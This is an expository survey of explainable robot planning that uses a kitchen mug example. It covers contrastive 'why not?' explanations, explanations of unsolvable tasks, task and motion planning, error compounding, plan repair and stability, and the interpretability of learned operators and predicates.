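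One common estimate is the length of a relaxed plan, which solves a simplified task where actions never make a true fact false. In the simplified kitchen, the robot's hand stays empty even after it picks up the mug, and the robot remains at every place it has visited. If it starts by going to the fridge, four more actions are enough: open the fridge, go to the table, pick up the mug and put the mug in the fridge. If it starts by going to the table, four more are also enough: pick up the mug, go to the fridge, open it and put the mug in.

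The two first moves therefore have the same estimate. If the planner breaks ties alphabetically, it goes to the fridge because F comes before T. That accurately describes the search, but the overseer learns nothing useful about the kitchen from it. In the real task, going to the fridge first leaves six more steps, and going to the table first leaves seven, because the robot must open the door before it fills its hand. The estimate leaves out this constraint, which would explain the choice.

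Fox and colleagues argue that people who want an explanation don't want the steps of an algorithm restated in plain English. Terms like "heuristic distance" mean little to someone who doesn't build planners, and "because it got me closer to the goal" states the obvious. A record of the steps is more useful to programmers, since most planners follow a known rule and make the same choice in the same situation.

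Sometimes, though, the real reason for a step is a limit of the search. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues study why a robot took one path through space rather than another. The path a user expected may be worse by the planner's criteria or break a constraint, but the planner may also have stopped before finding it. In one simulation, a planner with a limit of ten seconds missed the path that a hypothetical user expected. The explanation was that it would have found the path with a limit of 30 seconds. A user can understand and act on this explanation without reading the record.

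### Answering "why not?" with another plan

Fox and colleagues propose answering "why not B?" by making the planner use B and seeing what happens. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) describes a program that does this as a wrapper around an existing planner, and Krarup and colleagues developed the method in full:

1. The user asks a contrastive question about the plan.
2. The program turns the question into a constraint, such as "the plan must include B" or "A must come after B".
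3. It adds the constraint to the planning task, and the same planner solves the restricted task.
4. It checks the new plan against the original task and shows the two plans side by side, with their costs.

The user can then accept the original plan, prefer the new one or ask another question. Krarup and colleagues write the restricted task as Π′ = Π × φ, where Π is the planning task and φ is the constraint. Any plan for Π′ is also a plan for Π, because the constraint only rules plans out. After three questions, the task is ((Π × φ₁) × φ₂) × φ₃.

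The constraint must be in a form that an ordinary planner accepts. To force an action into the plan, the program adds a predicate meaning "this action has been done", makes it an effect of the action, and adds it to the goal. The planner then treats the user's suggestion like any other goal.

Suppose a visitor asks the mug robot, "Why did you go to the fridge first, rather than the table?" The planner must then find a plan whose first step is "go from the sink to the table". It returns the eight-step plan with the detour, in which the robot visits the table, goes to the fridge to open it, and then comes back for the mug. Comparing the two plans shows that going to the table first adds one trip.

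The answer is correct but may not satisfy her, because the new plan includes the action she asked for and then returns to the original plan as soon as possible. Fox and colleagues foresaw this problem. They suggest forbidding the planner from returning to the state where the user's action was inserted, but note that it may still rejoin the old plan a few steps later. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a suggested action will serve any purpose in the new plan.

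The visitor probably meant that the robot should collect the mug while at the table. She can then ask, "Why not pick up the mug before opening the fridge?" When the planner has to follow this order, it finds no plan. She learns that her idea is impossible, but not that this is because the robot has only one hand.

Comparing plans can reveal more when delaying a step has knock-on effects. In an example from Krarup and colleagues, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between shelves. Tom prepares a shelf eight minutes into the plan, although Jerry doesn't need it until near the end. A causal link would show only that Jerry needs the shelf. A user asks why Tom doesn't prepare it at least eight minutes later. In a new plan with that delay, Tom is still blocking the way to the shelf when Jerry is ready to deliver, and the job finishes 7.5 minutes later than in the original plan. Tom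 also gets nothing else done in the time freed by the delay.

### What people gain from comparisons

Krarup and colleagues tested their system on 20 volunteers, who explored the warehouse plan until they were satisfied with their understanding. Half saw the original and alternative plans with the differences shown in colour and the costs highlighted. The other half saw the same kind of plans side by side without these aids. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. People with highlighting asked more questions on average (5.1, compared with 3.7) and spent about three minutes longer.

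Both groups received alternative plans, so the study shows the value of highlighting the differences between plans, not of contrastive explanation itself. It measured satisfaction and did not test whether people could trace a step correctly. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁷ looks too small for 20 people, probably because the test treated each person's ratings as independent. Some participants still wanted the rules behind the plan or the logic behind an action, which a comparison of two plans doesn't supply.

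Comparing two forty-step plans also takes a lot of reading. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which the robot compares the plans and describes the result in words. If someone says "bring me a drink", the robot may have a plan for each drink available. It compares two plans by cost, expected duration and number of tasks, applies logical rules to decide which is better, and reports how they differ. The user can choose how much detail to hear. Across several planning domains, these accounts were shorter than those of an earlier method because they left out what the plans had in common. The evaluation used objective measures, so it does not show whether people understood the plans better. The method also explains only why one plan is better than one other, which partly answers "why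 this plan?".

Another way to keep explanations short is to include only the reasons relevant to the question asked. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this for agents whose programmers have written out the possible ways of achieving each goal as a tree. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of this step has six parts, including that a colleague is not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is why the agent took its own card rather than a colleague's, the explanation needs only two parts, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use that one. This requires no new planning, but the alternative in the question has to be somewhere in the tree.

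In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of contrastive explanations stayed about the same even as full explanations grew beyond ten parts. This suggests the method could work for complicated behaviour.

Winikoff also analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations and a third received none. Median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 respectively. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

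Participants preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to throwing it in the air. Winikoff suggests that participants hadn't considered throwing it, so the comparison left out what they wanted to know, such as whether the pancake was ready to flip.

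### Explaining why there is no plan

If the visitor asks the mug robot for something impossible, "no plan found" is a poor explanation. Fox and colleagues note that planners are generally bad at proving that a task has no solution. Even when a planner can prove it by checking every possibility, it is very hard to turn that search into a short argument.

One approach is to look for goals that conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) defines a minimal unsolvable subset as a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists for any smaller selection from it. A minimal correction set is a set of goals to give up so that the rest become achievable, where giving up only some of them would not be enough. In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match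 are both in the evening, so those two goals conflict, and dropping either one resolves the conflict.

If we treat the visitor's constraint as a goal, the mug errand has a similar conflict. The robot can put the mug in the fridge or pick up the mug before opening the fridge, but not both. Leaving the fridge shut at the end is not part of the conflict. This narrows the problem to two requirements, but to understand why they clash, the visitor still needs to know that opening the fridge requires an empty hand and that picking up the mug first would fill it.

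A plan with many goals can involve many conflicts. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 131 lay participants 15 minutes to choose goals for a family afternoon with the highest total value. The 19 available goals produced 224 conflicts and 313 possible corrections. Half the participants asked questions by picking from fixed templates, and half could write to a language model or click on questions it suggested. A conventional planner and conflict-finding program supplied the facts in both cases. Average scores were almost the same, at 20.8 out of 27 with the language model and 20.5 with the templates, and only about one person in seven in either group found the best possible selection. People rated the language model as more helpful, but their results with it were not significantly better.

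Proving that a task has no plan is harder when the task involves physical quantities such as speed or water level. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends contrastive explanation to systems that combine separate actions with continuous change. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a system has a plan, so when a planner fails, the user can't tell whether the task is impossible or just too hard for the planner. Sarwar proposes checking whether the system could reach the goal within set bounds, which can prove that no plan exists within them.

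Sarwar explains the failure by identifying waypoints, which every route to the goal must pass through, and analysing which of them the system can reach. Under the visitor's constraint, the mug robot's waypoints would be holding the mug and then opening the fridge. The robot can hold the mug but can't then open the fridge, so the explanation can identify the fridge door as the obstacle. Sarwar also uses model reconciliation, which corrects the user's mistaken beliefs about the system.

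### Limits of asking and replanning

Contrastive explanation depends on the user asking a good question. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, lay users often struggled to think of questions and kept to a narrow range. The main study offered suggested questions, which made up 61.7% of the 1,679 questions that the language-model group asked. Suggestions make it easier to begin, but they also steer users toward the parts of the plan that the software selects.

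The user and the planner must also share a vocabulary. Krarup and colleagues require both to use the same names for actions, predicates and objects. A question such as "why did that pallet take so long?" can't be translated directly if the model has no way to limit the time between two actions, so the user has to ask a series of narrower questions instead. Brandão and colleagues face a similar problem with paths that users draw by hand, which may pass through obstacles. Their program looks for the nearest feasible path and asks whether the user meant that one.

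Each question also requires a new planning run. Krarup and colleagues measured the delay using 840 computer-generated questions about 12 problems from planning competitions. The median extra planning time was less than four seconds for every problem, but the planner failed to answer 86 questions within its limit, usually three minutes. It failed most often on questions that removed an action, missing 30 of 120. In a second test, the researchers added up to 12 constraints in succession to each of 30 problems, and the planner still solved 20 of them with all 12 in place. Such delays may be acceptable when someone is approving a plan in an office but too long when that person is standing in front of a moving robot.

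The comparison also depends on the quality of the plans that the planner finds. Some of the random constraints led to better plans than the originals because they happened to steer the search away from unpromising options. If the user's idea looks worse in a comparison, the planner may just have found a poor way to carry it out. Which plan is worse also depends on the measure, since a plan with more steps may take less time.

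Finally, every answer depends on which operators the planner has. The visitor learned that the robot couldn't pick up the mug before opening the fridge, which is true with its five operators. Suppose the real robot can also put a mug down beside the fridge, but nobody has written an operator for this. It could then go to the table, pick up the mug, go to the fridge, put the mug down, open the door, pick up the mug again, put it in and close the door. This plan has eight steps instead of seven, but it might well be faster because it takes two trips across the kitchen instead of three. The planner was correct that no such plan exists with its five operators, and further questions wouldn't reveal the plan because the planner would use the same incomplete list to answer them.

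## Why may the robot do something other than what it planned?

A planner with a complete list of operators can still produce a plan that the robot can't carry out as written. Operators describe the world in facts that are true or false, while moving a robot's arm and wheels requires distances, angles and speeds. The planner or the robot has to make many choices that don't appear in the plan, and if no combination of choices works, the robot needs a different plan.

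### What the plan leaves open

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a plan can correctly put picking before placing without specifying the physical details. The robot needs a place to stand, a grip on the object, a direction to approach from and enough room to move the object. If the mug robot had only ten ways to carry out each of its seven steps, the same written plan would cover ten million (10⁷) physical behaviours.

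Most of these choices would look much the same to a bystander, but some matter later. If the fridge shelves are close together, the robot has to hold the mug by its side, because a hand on top wouldn't fit. The robot then uses this grip at step 4 because of the shelf at step 6. An overseer who asks why the robot holds the mug so awkwardly won't find this reason in the plan's causal links, which connect only facts that appear in the operators.

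*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents a method that coordinates learned skills by estimating how likely a whole sequence is to succeed and maximising that probability. A robot that works this way may finish more tasks, but it will probably choose more of its movements to help with actions several steps later.

### Planning actions and movements together

Task and motion planning chooses both the sequence of actions and the grasps, positions and paths that realise them. Systems differ in detail, but a typical one works like this:

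1. A task planner proposes a sequence of ground actions.
2. The program picks physical values for the first action. In *Receding Horizon Task and Motion Planning in Changing Environments* (2020), "place the object onto the table" becomes a target position (x, y, z) and a set of joint positions that reaches it. Some planners learn which values to try first.
3. It checks whether the arm can reach the target and whether the arm would hit anything there. This is quick, and a failure saves the cost of looking for a path.
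4. A motion planner looks for a path without collisions. If it finds one, the program moves on to the next action.
5. If no path exists or the search runs out of time, the program backtracks. It can try another grasp or position, change a choice it made for an earlier action, or ask the task planner for a different sequence.

The last option works better if the program can identify what went wrong. *An Anytime Algorithm for Task and Motion MDPs* (2018) describes a procedure that can return a reason for the failure, along with the movements it had worked out so far. In an example from *An Anytime Hierarchical Approach for Stochastic Task and Motion Planning* (2021), a robot has to pick up a red object surrounded by others. The program samples a grasp, finds that every path to it hits something, and identifies a blue and a green object as obstructions. It can then add these facts to the task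 and plan again.

### A stool in front of the fridge

Suppose someone has left a stool in the way of the fridge door. The task planner still proposes the original seven steps, because the preconditions of "open" don't include clear space in front of the door. The motion planner finds a path for step 1 but fails at step 2. Changing where the robot stands or how it grips the handle doesn't help, because the door would still hit the stool.

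The planner now adds the fact that the stool obstructs the door. With its five original operators, the robot would have no plan at all, because it could pick up the stool but never put it down. If it also has a "put down" operator, it can find this plan:

1. go from the sink to the fridge
2. pick up the stool
3. go from the fridge to the table
4. put down the stool
5. go from the table to the fridge
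6. open the fridge
7. go from the fridge to the table
8. pick up the mug
9. go from the table to the fridge
10. put the mug in the fridge
11. close the fridge

Someone who had read only the first plan would have no reason to expect the four extra steps. Two other plans are also the same length. In one, the robot leaves the stool at the sink. In the other, it leaves the stool at the table, picks up the mug there, and puts the mug down beside the fridge to free its hand for the door. An overseer who has just learned that this robot always opens the door before it fetches the mug would find that this last plan breaks that rule.

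If the robot can see the stool from the sink, the planner can produce the longer plan before anyone approves it. But if the robot doesn't see the stool until it reaches the fridge, the overseer will already have approved seven steps and will then see the robot do something different.

Planners also differ in how much they learn from a failure. *Factored Task and Motion Planning with Combined Optimization, Sampling and Learning* (2024) describes a planner that forbids the opening sequence that failed, here "go to the fridge, open the fridge". This is safe because any plan that begins with an impossible sequence is also impossible. But it doesn't rule out going to the fridge by way of the table and trying the same door. The causal link between moving the stool and opening the door exists only in the geometry, so the planner needs a deeper geometric analysis to find it.

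*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, describes how planning can stall when a planner reduces clutter to a single fact such as "reachable". The task planner keeps proposing logically correct sequences and the motion planner keeps rejecting them, possibly without end, while a bystander would see only a robot standing still.

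### The downward refinement property

A robot would never have to abandon a sequence of actions for geometric reasons if its planning task had the downward refinement property. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) defines this property for planners that solve a simplified, abstract version of a problem before the concrete one. The property holds if, whenever a concrete solution exists, every abstract solution can be turned into a concrete one without backtracking between levels. For a robot, this means that every sequence of actions that is valid in the abstract problem can be carried out with some set of grasps, positions and paths.

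The kitchen with the stool lacks the property because a concrete solution exists, in which the robot moves the stool, but the seven-step plan can't be turned into one. Bacchus and Yang mainly studied planners that create the abstract problem by dropping preconditions. Robot operators similarly omit a real precondition, "nothing is in the way of the door", because nobody wrote it down.

In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang call the downward refinement property a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice". They use p for the probability that a given abstract solution can be refined to the next level, so the property holds when p = 1. In their experiments with two planners, abstraction made the search more efficient only when most abstract solutions could be refined, and otherwise sometimes made it slower.

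For an overseer, p is roughly the chance that the robot can carry out the first plan she reads. If p is 1/4 and the attempts are independent, the planner needs four attempts on average to find a plan that works. But the attempts are rarely independent. For example, every plan that opens the fridge without moving the stool fails, so the planner may go through many similar plans before it tries something new.

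Robot tasks usually lack the property because reach and clutter depend on exact shapes and positions, which a few true-or-false facts can't capture. One remedy is to look for problems with reach and clutter before planning. Yan, Mengdibayev and colleagues (2025), in *Using VLM Reasoning to Constrain Task and Motion Planning*, give a vision-language model images and a description of the domain and ask it for constraints on the task planner. In three test domains, this greatly reduced planning time and in some cases eliminated the geometric failures. It should also help an overseer, because the first plan she sees is more likely to include moving the stool, but the experiments didn't test people's understanding.

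Planning systems still often fail to find a plan. On *LADDER*, a system that hands symbolic goals to a task and motion planner found no plan for 50.9% of its subgoals. The tasks were possible, since scripted robots had completed all of them. Geometry may not explain every failure, because the system can also misread the scene or the goal.

### How errors compound

A robot with a workable plan can still drop the mug. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. As with a person's predictions, a 95% chance at each step falls to 77% over five steps and 36% over twenty. At 95% per step, the seven-step mug errand succeeds 70% of the time, and the eleven-step version with the stool succeeds 57% of the time. To finish twenty steps 95% of the time, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.7% at each step.

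A robot that notices a failure can try again. Suppose each of twenty steps fails 5% of the time, and the robot can retry each step once with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and the robot finishes all twenty steps 95% of the time. It finishes without a retry only 36% of the time, so a robot can complete its task reliably and still depart from its written plan on most runs.

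A robot can depart from its plan many times in one attempt. *Stage by Stage* (2026) describes a system that adds recovery stages when an action fails. On difficult tasks in RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the system needed between 5.8 and 9.6 recovery stages per attempt. These tasks included stirring vegetables and closing a microwave door.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, used the same kitchens to compare the independence formula with actual results. Their learned controller succeeded on 80% of single-skill tasks. They then combined it with a planner on 20 tasks that required moving around the kitchen, with five attempts at each:

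| Task length | Success predicted by independence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 subtasks (13 tasks) | 49.6% | 23.1% |
| 5–15 subtasks (7 tasks) | 25.0% | 11.4% |
| All 20 tasks | 41.0% | 19.0% |

The robot did less than half as well as the formula predicted. Part of the gap may be because the subtasks were harder than the single-skill tasks, which made the 80% figure too high for them. The shortfall was proportionally about the same for short and long tasks, which suggests that errors building up over time aren't the only cause. This comparison is rough, though, because the longer group had just 35 attempts.

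The skills also aren't independent, because each one starts wherever the previous one left the robot. Wang and colleagues traced 53.1% of the 81 failures to local manipulation, such as a bad grasp, 25.9% to navigation and the position of the robot's base, and 21.0% to task planning. In many of the navigation failures, the robot reached the right part of the kitchen but stopped where its arm couldn't easily do the next action. The plan would still look correct there, because "robot at the fridge" would be true.

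Giving the robot ways to check and correct its position raised success from 29% to 40%, the largest gain from any of four additions. Together, the four raised success from 19% to 47%. On new starting positions, success rose from 18% to 49%. The corrections are small movements that aren't among the planned subtasks, so in this case some departure from the plan made the robot more dependable.

One step can also succeed and make the next one fail. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot that had to open the top drawer and put a bowl inside. The robot opened the drawer, but the open drawer then blocked it from reaching the bowl. A person reading the two steps beforehand would probably have approved them.

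Retries aren't independent either, because whatever made a step fail the first time may also make the retry fail. On *LADDER*, half of the failed attempts by systems with learned controllers completed no further subgoal after the first 28% of the time allowed. The robot often spent the rest moving aimlessly and trying to reach the same object. So the estimate of 95% with one retry per step is probably optimistic.

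A planner that is wrong about the present state of the scene may repeat a finished step or skip an unfinished one, even if its original plan was sound. On *LADDER*, the best vision-language models correctly broke instructions into steps for 93.1% of scenes, but none identified the full state of the scene more than 70.8% of the time. The strongest complete system, which used GPT-6 Astra to select movements one at a time, finished 62.0% of the tasks.

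### Replanning and plan stability

When trying again doesn't work, the robot needs a new plan. An early SRI robot that used STRIPS had a program called PLANEX, which recognised when a plan had failed and replanned. People and other robots can also make a plan fail, for example by moving an object it depends on.

When something changes, the simplest response is to replan from scratch from the current situation. The planner does not favor keeping any of the old plan, so a small change can alter the plan a lot. Suppose one order of ten errands takes 300 seconds and a very different order takes 301. The planner chooses the first. If a closed door then adds two seconds to the first order, the planner switches to the second. The robot saves one second, but an overseer who had learned the first order has to learn the new one.

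Plan stability is the similarity between the old plan and the new one. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argue that it is a valuable property in its own right. They measure the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them:

D(old, new) = number of actions only in the old plan + number of actions only in the new plan

Each repetition of an action counts separately. A distance of zero means the two plans contain the same actions the same number of times. The eleven-step plan above has a distance of 4 from the original, because it keeps all seven original actions and adds four.

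The measure ignores order, so it is less useful for predicting what will surprise a person. The plan in which the robot fetches the mug before opening the door also has a distance of 4, although it reverses the order the overseer had learned. If a planner only reorders ten single-action errands, the distance is zero even if every errand changes position.

Plan repair changes the old plan to fit the new situation. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues built a repair method on an existing planner, LPG, and compared it with replanning. Repair kept more of the old plan than replanning did and could find a new one more efficiently. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), which compares repair methods for planners that break large tasks into smaller ones, still cites this result as a reason to repair plans.

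Repairing a plan is less useful when the situation has changed a lot, because many of the old actions may no longer help. Keeping them can also make the new plan longer than necessary. But if someone has spent an hour checking a forty-step plan, a repair that changes four steps saves her much of that work. She still has to check how the new steps affect the old ones, since a new step may undo a condition that an old step needs.

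Replanning is even harder to anticipate when the planner doesn't always respond in the same way. Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, used a language model to choose skills for two physical robots and to revise its plans after failures. They found that the model's behaviour was non-deterministic, sometimes inefficient, and heavily dependent on the wording of its instructions. A robot controlled this way may recover from a dropped object differently each time.

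### Mistakes that appear later

Some errors don't cause a visible failure straight away. Suppose the mug robot opens the fridge only halfway at step 2. The fridge still counts as open, so the robot continues. At step 6 the mug hits the edge of the door. This looks like a clumsy placement, but the cause was four steps earlier, so repeating step 6 won't fix it. If the robot were loading ten items, the half-open door could cause trouble up to forty steps later.

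Kim and colleagues describe this as a general feature of long manipulation tasks. An early mistake in planning, or in matching words to objects, can have no visible effect until the robot touches something later. Each step may look competent while the risk builds up. By the time the failure appears, the robot may be unable to recover, for example because the mug has broken.

This limits what an overseer can conclude from a plan that has passed a formal check. Kim and colleagues point out that such a check covers only what the plan's model includes, so it doesn't show that physical contact will be safe. In the half-open fridge example, every precondition holds in the model until the collision.

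Tracing a delayed failure to its source takes detailed records. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest error that the robot never recovered from, ignoring any that it corrected within its next three replanning attempts. For each failure, human reviewers checked three AI-generated diagnoses against video, the planner's history and the simulator's record of every object. Three reviewers all agreed on 26 of 30 sampled failures. A real kitchen has no simulator record, so an investigator might have only the robot's own camera images to show how far the door was open.

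## What changes when the operators are learned from data?

In the examples so far, people wrote the operators and chose the words in them. Doing this for every object and room takes a lot of work, and people can easily leave something out, so some robots learn their operators from recordings of successful tasks. A plan built from learned operators still lists steps with preconditions and effects, but nobody chose those preconditions and effects to make sense to a reader.

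Zhang, Dean and Ramirez-Amaro (2026) note in *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Planning for Long-Horizon Tasks* that symbolic planning is easier to interpret because humans typically supply the knowledge behind its symbols. In their system, people define operators such as "lift" and "stack", and the robot learns only the movements, which it chained together successfully about 95% of the time. An overseer therefore knows what "stack" is supposed to mean, even if she can't interpret the controller that does it. When the robot learns the operators too, she has less information about what they mean.

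### From demonstrations to operators

Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, describe a simple method that learns from 50 to 200 demonstrations. Each demonstration is a series of transitions, and each transition records the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. If the robot already has its predicates, the program takes three steps:

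1. It labels every recorded state with the predicates that are true in it.
2. It groups transitions that used the same controller and changed the same facts, treating the particular objects as interchangeable.
3. It turns each group into one operator. The effects are the changes that define the group. The preconditions are the facts that were true before every transition in the group, leaving out any fact about an object that fills no slot.

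Suppose a kitchen robot has recorded four transitions:

| Transition | True before the action | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | robot at the table; mug at the table; hand empty; mug dirty; fridge open | robot holding the mug; mug no longer at the table; hand not empty |
| 2 | robot at the sink; plate at the sink; hand empty; plate clean; fridge open | robot holding the plate; plate no longer at the sink; hand not empty |
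| 3 | robot at the fridge; robot holding the plate; fridge open; plate clean | plate in the fridge; hand empty; robot no longer holding the plate |
| 4 | robot at the cupboard; robot holding the bowl; cupboard open; bowl clean | bowl in the cupboard; hand empty; robot no longer holding the bowl |

The first two transitions form a group with slots for an object and a place. The fridge was open both times, but it fills neither slot, so the program ignores it. One object was dirty and the other clean, so the program drops both facts. The remaining preconditions are that the robot and the object are both at the place and the hand is empty. This is the same "pick up" operator that a person wrote earlier.

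The other two transitions give "put in". The learned operator has the same three preconditions as the hand-written version, but it also requires the object to be clean, because both demonstrated objects happened to be clean. If the robot also has a "wash" operator, it will wash a dirty mug before putting it in the fridge. The plan will contain a causal link from washing the mug to putting it away, which an overseer could easily mistake for a hygiene rule. One more demonstration, with a dirty cup, would remove the condition.

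Something similar happened in a simulation where a robot paints objects and puts them in a box or on a shelf. Silver and colleagues show a learned operator for opening the box's lid with a precondition that no object is in any box, although their description of the physical constraints contains no such rule. Objects can enter the box only when it is open, and the robot has no action for closing the lid, so a closed box was probably empty in every demonstration.

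The method can also miss real conditions. "Open" has a slot for the fridge but none for a stool in front of it, so the program would discard any fact about the stool. Silver and colleagues accept this limitation because a suitable predicate can make up for it. For example, "nothing is in front of the fridge" describes only the fridge, so it could become a precondition, but only if the robot has that predicate.

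### Learning how to carry out the steps

A sampler is a program that proposes the grasps and positions an operator leaves unspecified. Silver and colleagues train two neural networks for each sampler. The first proposes values based on the features of the objects in the operator's slots, and the second accepts or rejects each proposed value.

The robot can learn the skill as well. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Athalye and colleagues, 2022) splits each demonstration wherever a contact between objects begins or ends, then groups the pieces by their effects. From each group it learns an operator, a sampler that proposes an exact state to aim for, and a policy that moves the robot towards that state. Together these three parts are called a neuro-symbolic skill. In four simulated environments, 100 to 250 demonstrations were enough for the robot to handle new objects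 and goals.

In one environment, the robot can press buttons with its gripper or with a stick. "The robot is holding the stick" is true wherever it grips, but distant buttons require a low grip, which the stick's holder sometimes blocks. The operator is the same for high and low grips. A record of failed attempts might show that a high grip couldn't reach the last button, but the sampler is a neural network, and its output doesn't include a reason for proposing a low grip.

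### Inventing the predicates

In predicate invention, the robot also learns its vocabulary of predicates, which so far has been given to it. Silver and colleagues supply only the predicates needed to state goals, which for stacking blocks are "on" and "on the table". Their program then builds 200 candidate predicates from comparisons such as "the block's height is at most this number", combined with "not" and "for every". It repeatedly adds the candidate that most reduces an estimate of planning time, and stops when no candidate reduces it further.

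To make this estimate, the program learns operators from the proposed vocabulary and uses them to generate plans. It then estimates the probability that the robot could carry out each plan:

P(plan works) = (1 − ε) × ε^|c − c*|

Here c is the number of actions in the plan, c* is the number in the demonstration, and ε is 0.00001. A plan as long as the demonstration has a probability of almost 1, and one that is a step longer or shorter has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The estimate also counts how much searching the planner did. It uses the length of each demonstration but not its content, and it does not measure whether a person would recognise the predicates.

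A program can still learn predicates that a person might well have chosen. With only "on" and "on the table", the planner produced plans that stacked blocks the robot hadn't picked up. The program then added predicates that amount to "holding", "nothing above" and "hand empty", in that order, after which planning succeeded.

Silver and colleagues tested the invented predicates on new tasks with more objects or harder goals. They compared them with predicates written by people and with predicates chosen for how accurately they predict the next state:

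| Environment | Chosen for planning speed | Chosen for prediction | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing blocks along a line | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Stacking blocks | 98.4% | 19.0% | 98.6% |
| Painting | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| Assembling with tools | 96.8% | 26.2% | 100.0% |

The invented predicates did about as well as the hand-written ones. Selecting predicates for prediction produced good ones, but too few for fast planning. The larger vocabulary needed to plan quickly averaged 22 predicates in the painting environment and 27 in the tools environment, including those supplied at the start. An overseer would have to learn all of them to read the operators.

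### Newer methods

These 2022 predicates are formulas over a few measured features, which limits them to simple descriptions of the world. In *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning*, Li, Silver and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach in five harder simulated environments, and it solved no tasks. Their system, IVNTR, uses a neural network for each predicate, so it can also work with detailed 3D scans.

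IVNTR first guesses whether each action makes an unnamed predicate true (+1), makes it false (−1) or leaves it unchanged (0). The guess provides training labels, since the predicate should be false before an action marked +1 and true after it. IVNTR then trains a network to produce those labels from the recorded states.

A bad guess gives contradictory labels to the same state. Suppose the robot always looks at an object just before grasping it, and the guess marks both actions +1. The predicate must then be true in the state between them, because looking has just made it true, and also false, because grasping is about to make it true. No network can fit both labels, so the error stays high and the program tries another pattern. From the patterns that do fit, it selects a set using the planning-time estimate from 2022. Each predicate starts as a pattern of changes, and the network finds some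 feature of the scene that follows the pattern, so nobody decides at any stage what the predicate is about.

IVNTR solved an average of 77% of new tasks across six simulated environments, with results ranging from 53.2% to 93.2%. None of the other learning methods tested exceeded 35% in any environment. On a four-legged robot with an arm, IVNTR succeeded in 78% of attempts at one kind of task and 55% at another, compared with 83% and 59% for planners an expert had built by hand.

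Li and colleagues also gave IVNTR the patterns of change from the expert's own predicates, so that it only had to train the networks. For stacking blocks, its success rate on new tasks was 62.8%, compared with 82.0% when it used the patterns it had found itself. For a measuring task, the rates were 61.2% and 65.6%. Requiring a robot to use concepts that people already use may therefore make it less capable, although the second difference is small and two environments are too few to establish a rule.

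*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes UniPred, which replaces much of this trial and error with a language model. The language model proposes predicates and the actions that change them. UniPred then trains a neural classifier to recognize each predicate from demonstrations and returns the classifier's error to the language model, which revises the proposal. About 20 demonstrations were enough for a table-clearing task. UniPred learned three to four times faster than methods that rely on demonstrations alone, and its success rate was two to four times that of methods that rely on a pre-trained model alone.

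### Symbols with no plain meaning

The programs label their predicates P1, P2 and so on. In the 2022 block-stacking examples, P1 means "holding" in one illustration and "not holding" in another, so knowing what a label means in one model doesn't help a reader interpret it in another. Silver and colleagues supply the plain-English meanings themselves after inspecting the formulas.

Some formulas are hard to put into words. In the painting environment, P4 is true of an object whose y-coordinate is at most −0.306. The robot needs P4 to be true before it can wash, dry or paint the object, and putting the object in the box or on the shelf makes P4 false. P4 probably means something like "not yet put away", but an overseer has to work this out by comparing several operators.

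A plausible English translation of a predicate may also be wrong. Silver and colleagues interpret one block-stacking predicate as "holding", but it is true when a block's height is above 0.875, so it is also true of a block resting on a tall enough tower. A reader who saw only the English word would miss this.

Learned preconditions also mix physical limits with the kind of advice that PDDL's designers left out. In a task where the robot places blocks along a line, the learned operator for picking up a block requires that the block isn't already on a target. The robot could physically pick up such a block, but doing so would never help. The condition makes planning faster, and Silver and colleagues' program invented a predicate to express it. An overseer reading the operator might conclude that the robot can't take a block off a target. If she asked for a plan in which it does, the planner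 would report that none exists.

### Classifiers that are neural networks

An overseer can at least check a formula against a measurement. A neural classifier has no formula to read, so she can only see which examples it accepts.

The operators offer some clues to what a learned predicate means. In one of IVNTR's environments, a robot has to arrange platforms, climb up to grasp an object and then drop it into a container. A predicate called P1_1 must be true before the robot can "grasp" the object or "pick" something up, and grasping makes it false. "Hasn't grasped the object yet" seems a better guess at its meaning than "hand empty", because the published table of effects lists no change to P1_1 when the robot picks something up. The operators show how the planner uses P1_1, but not what the network responds to in the scene.

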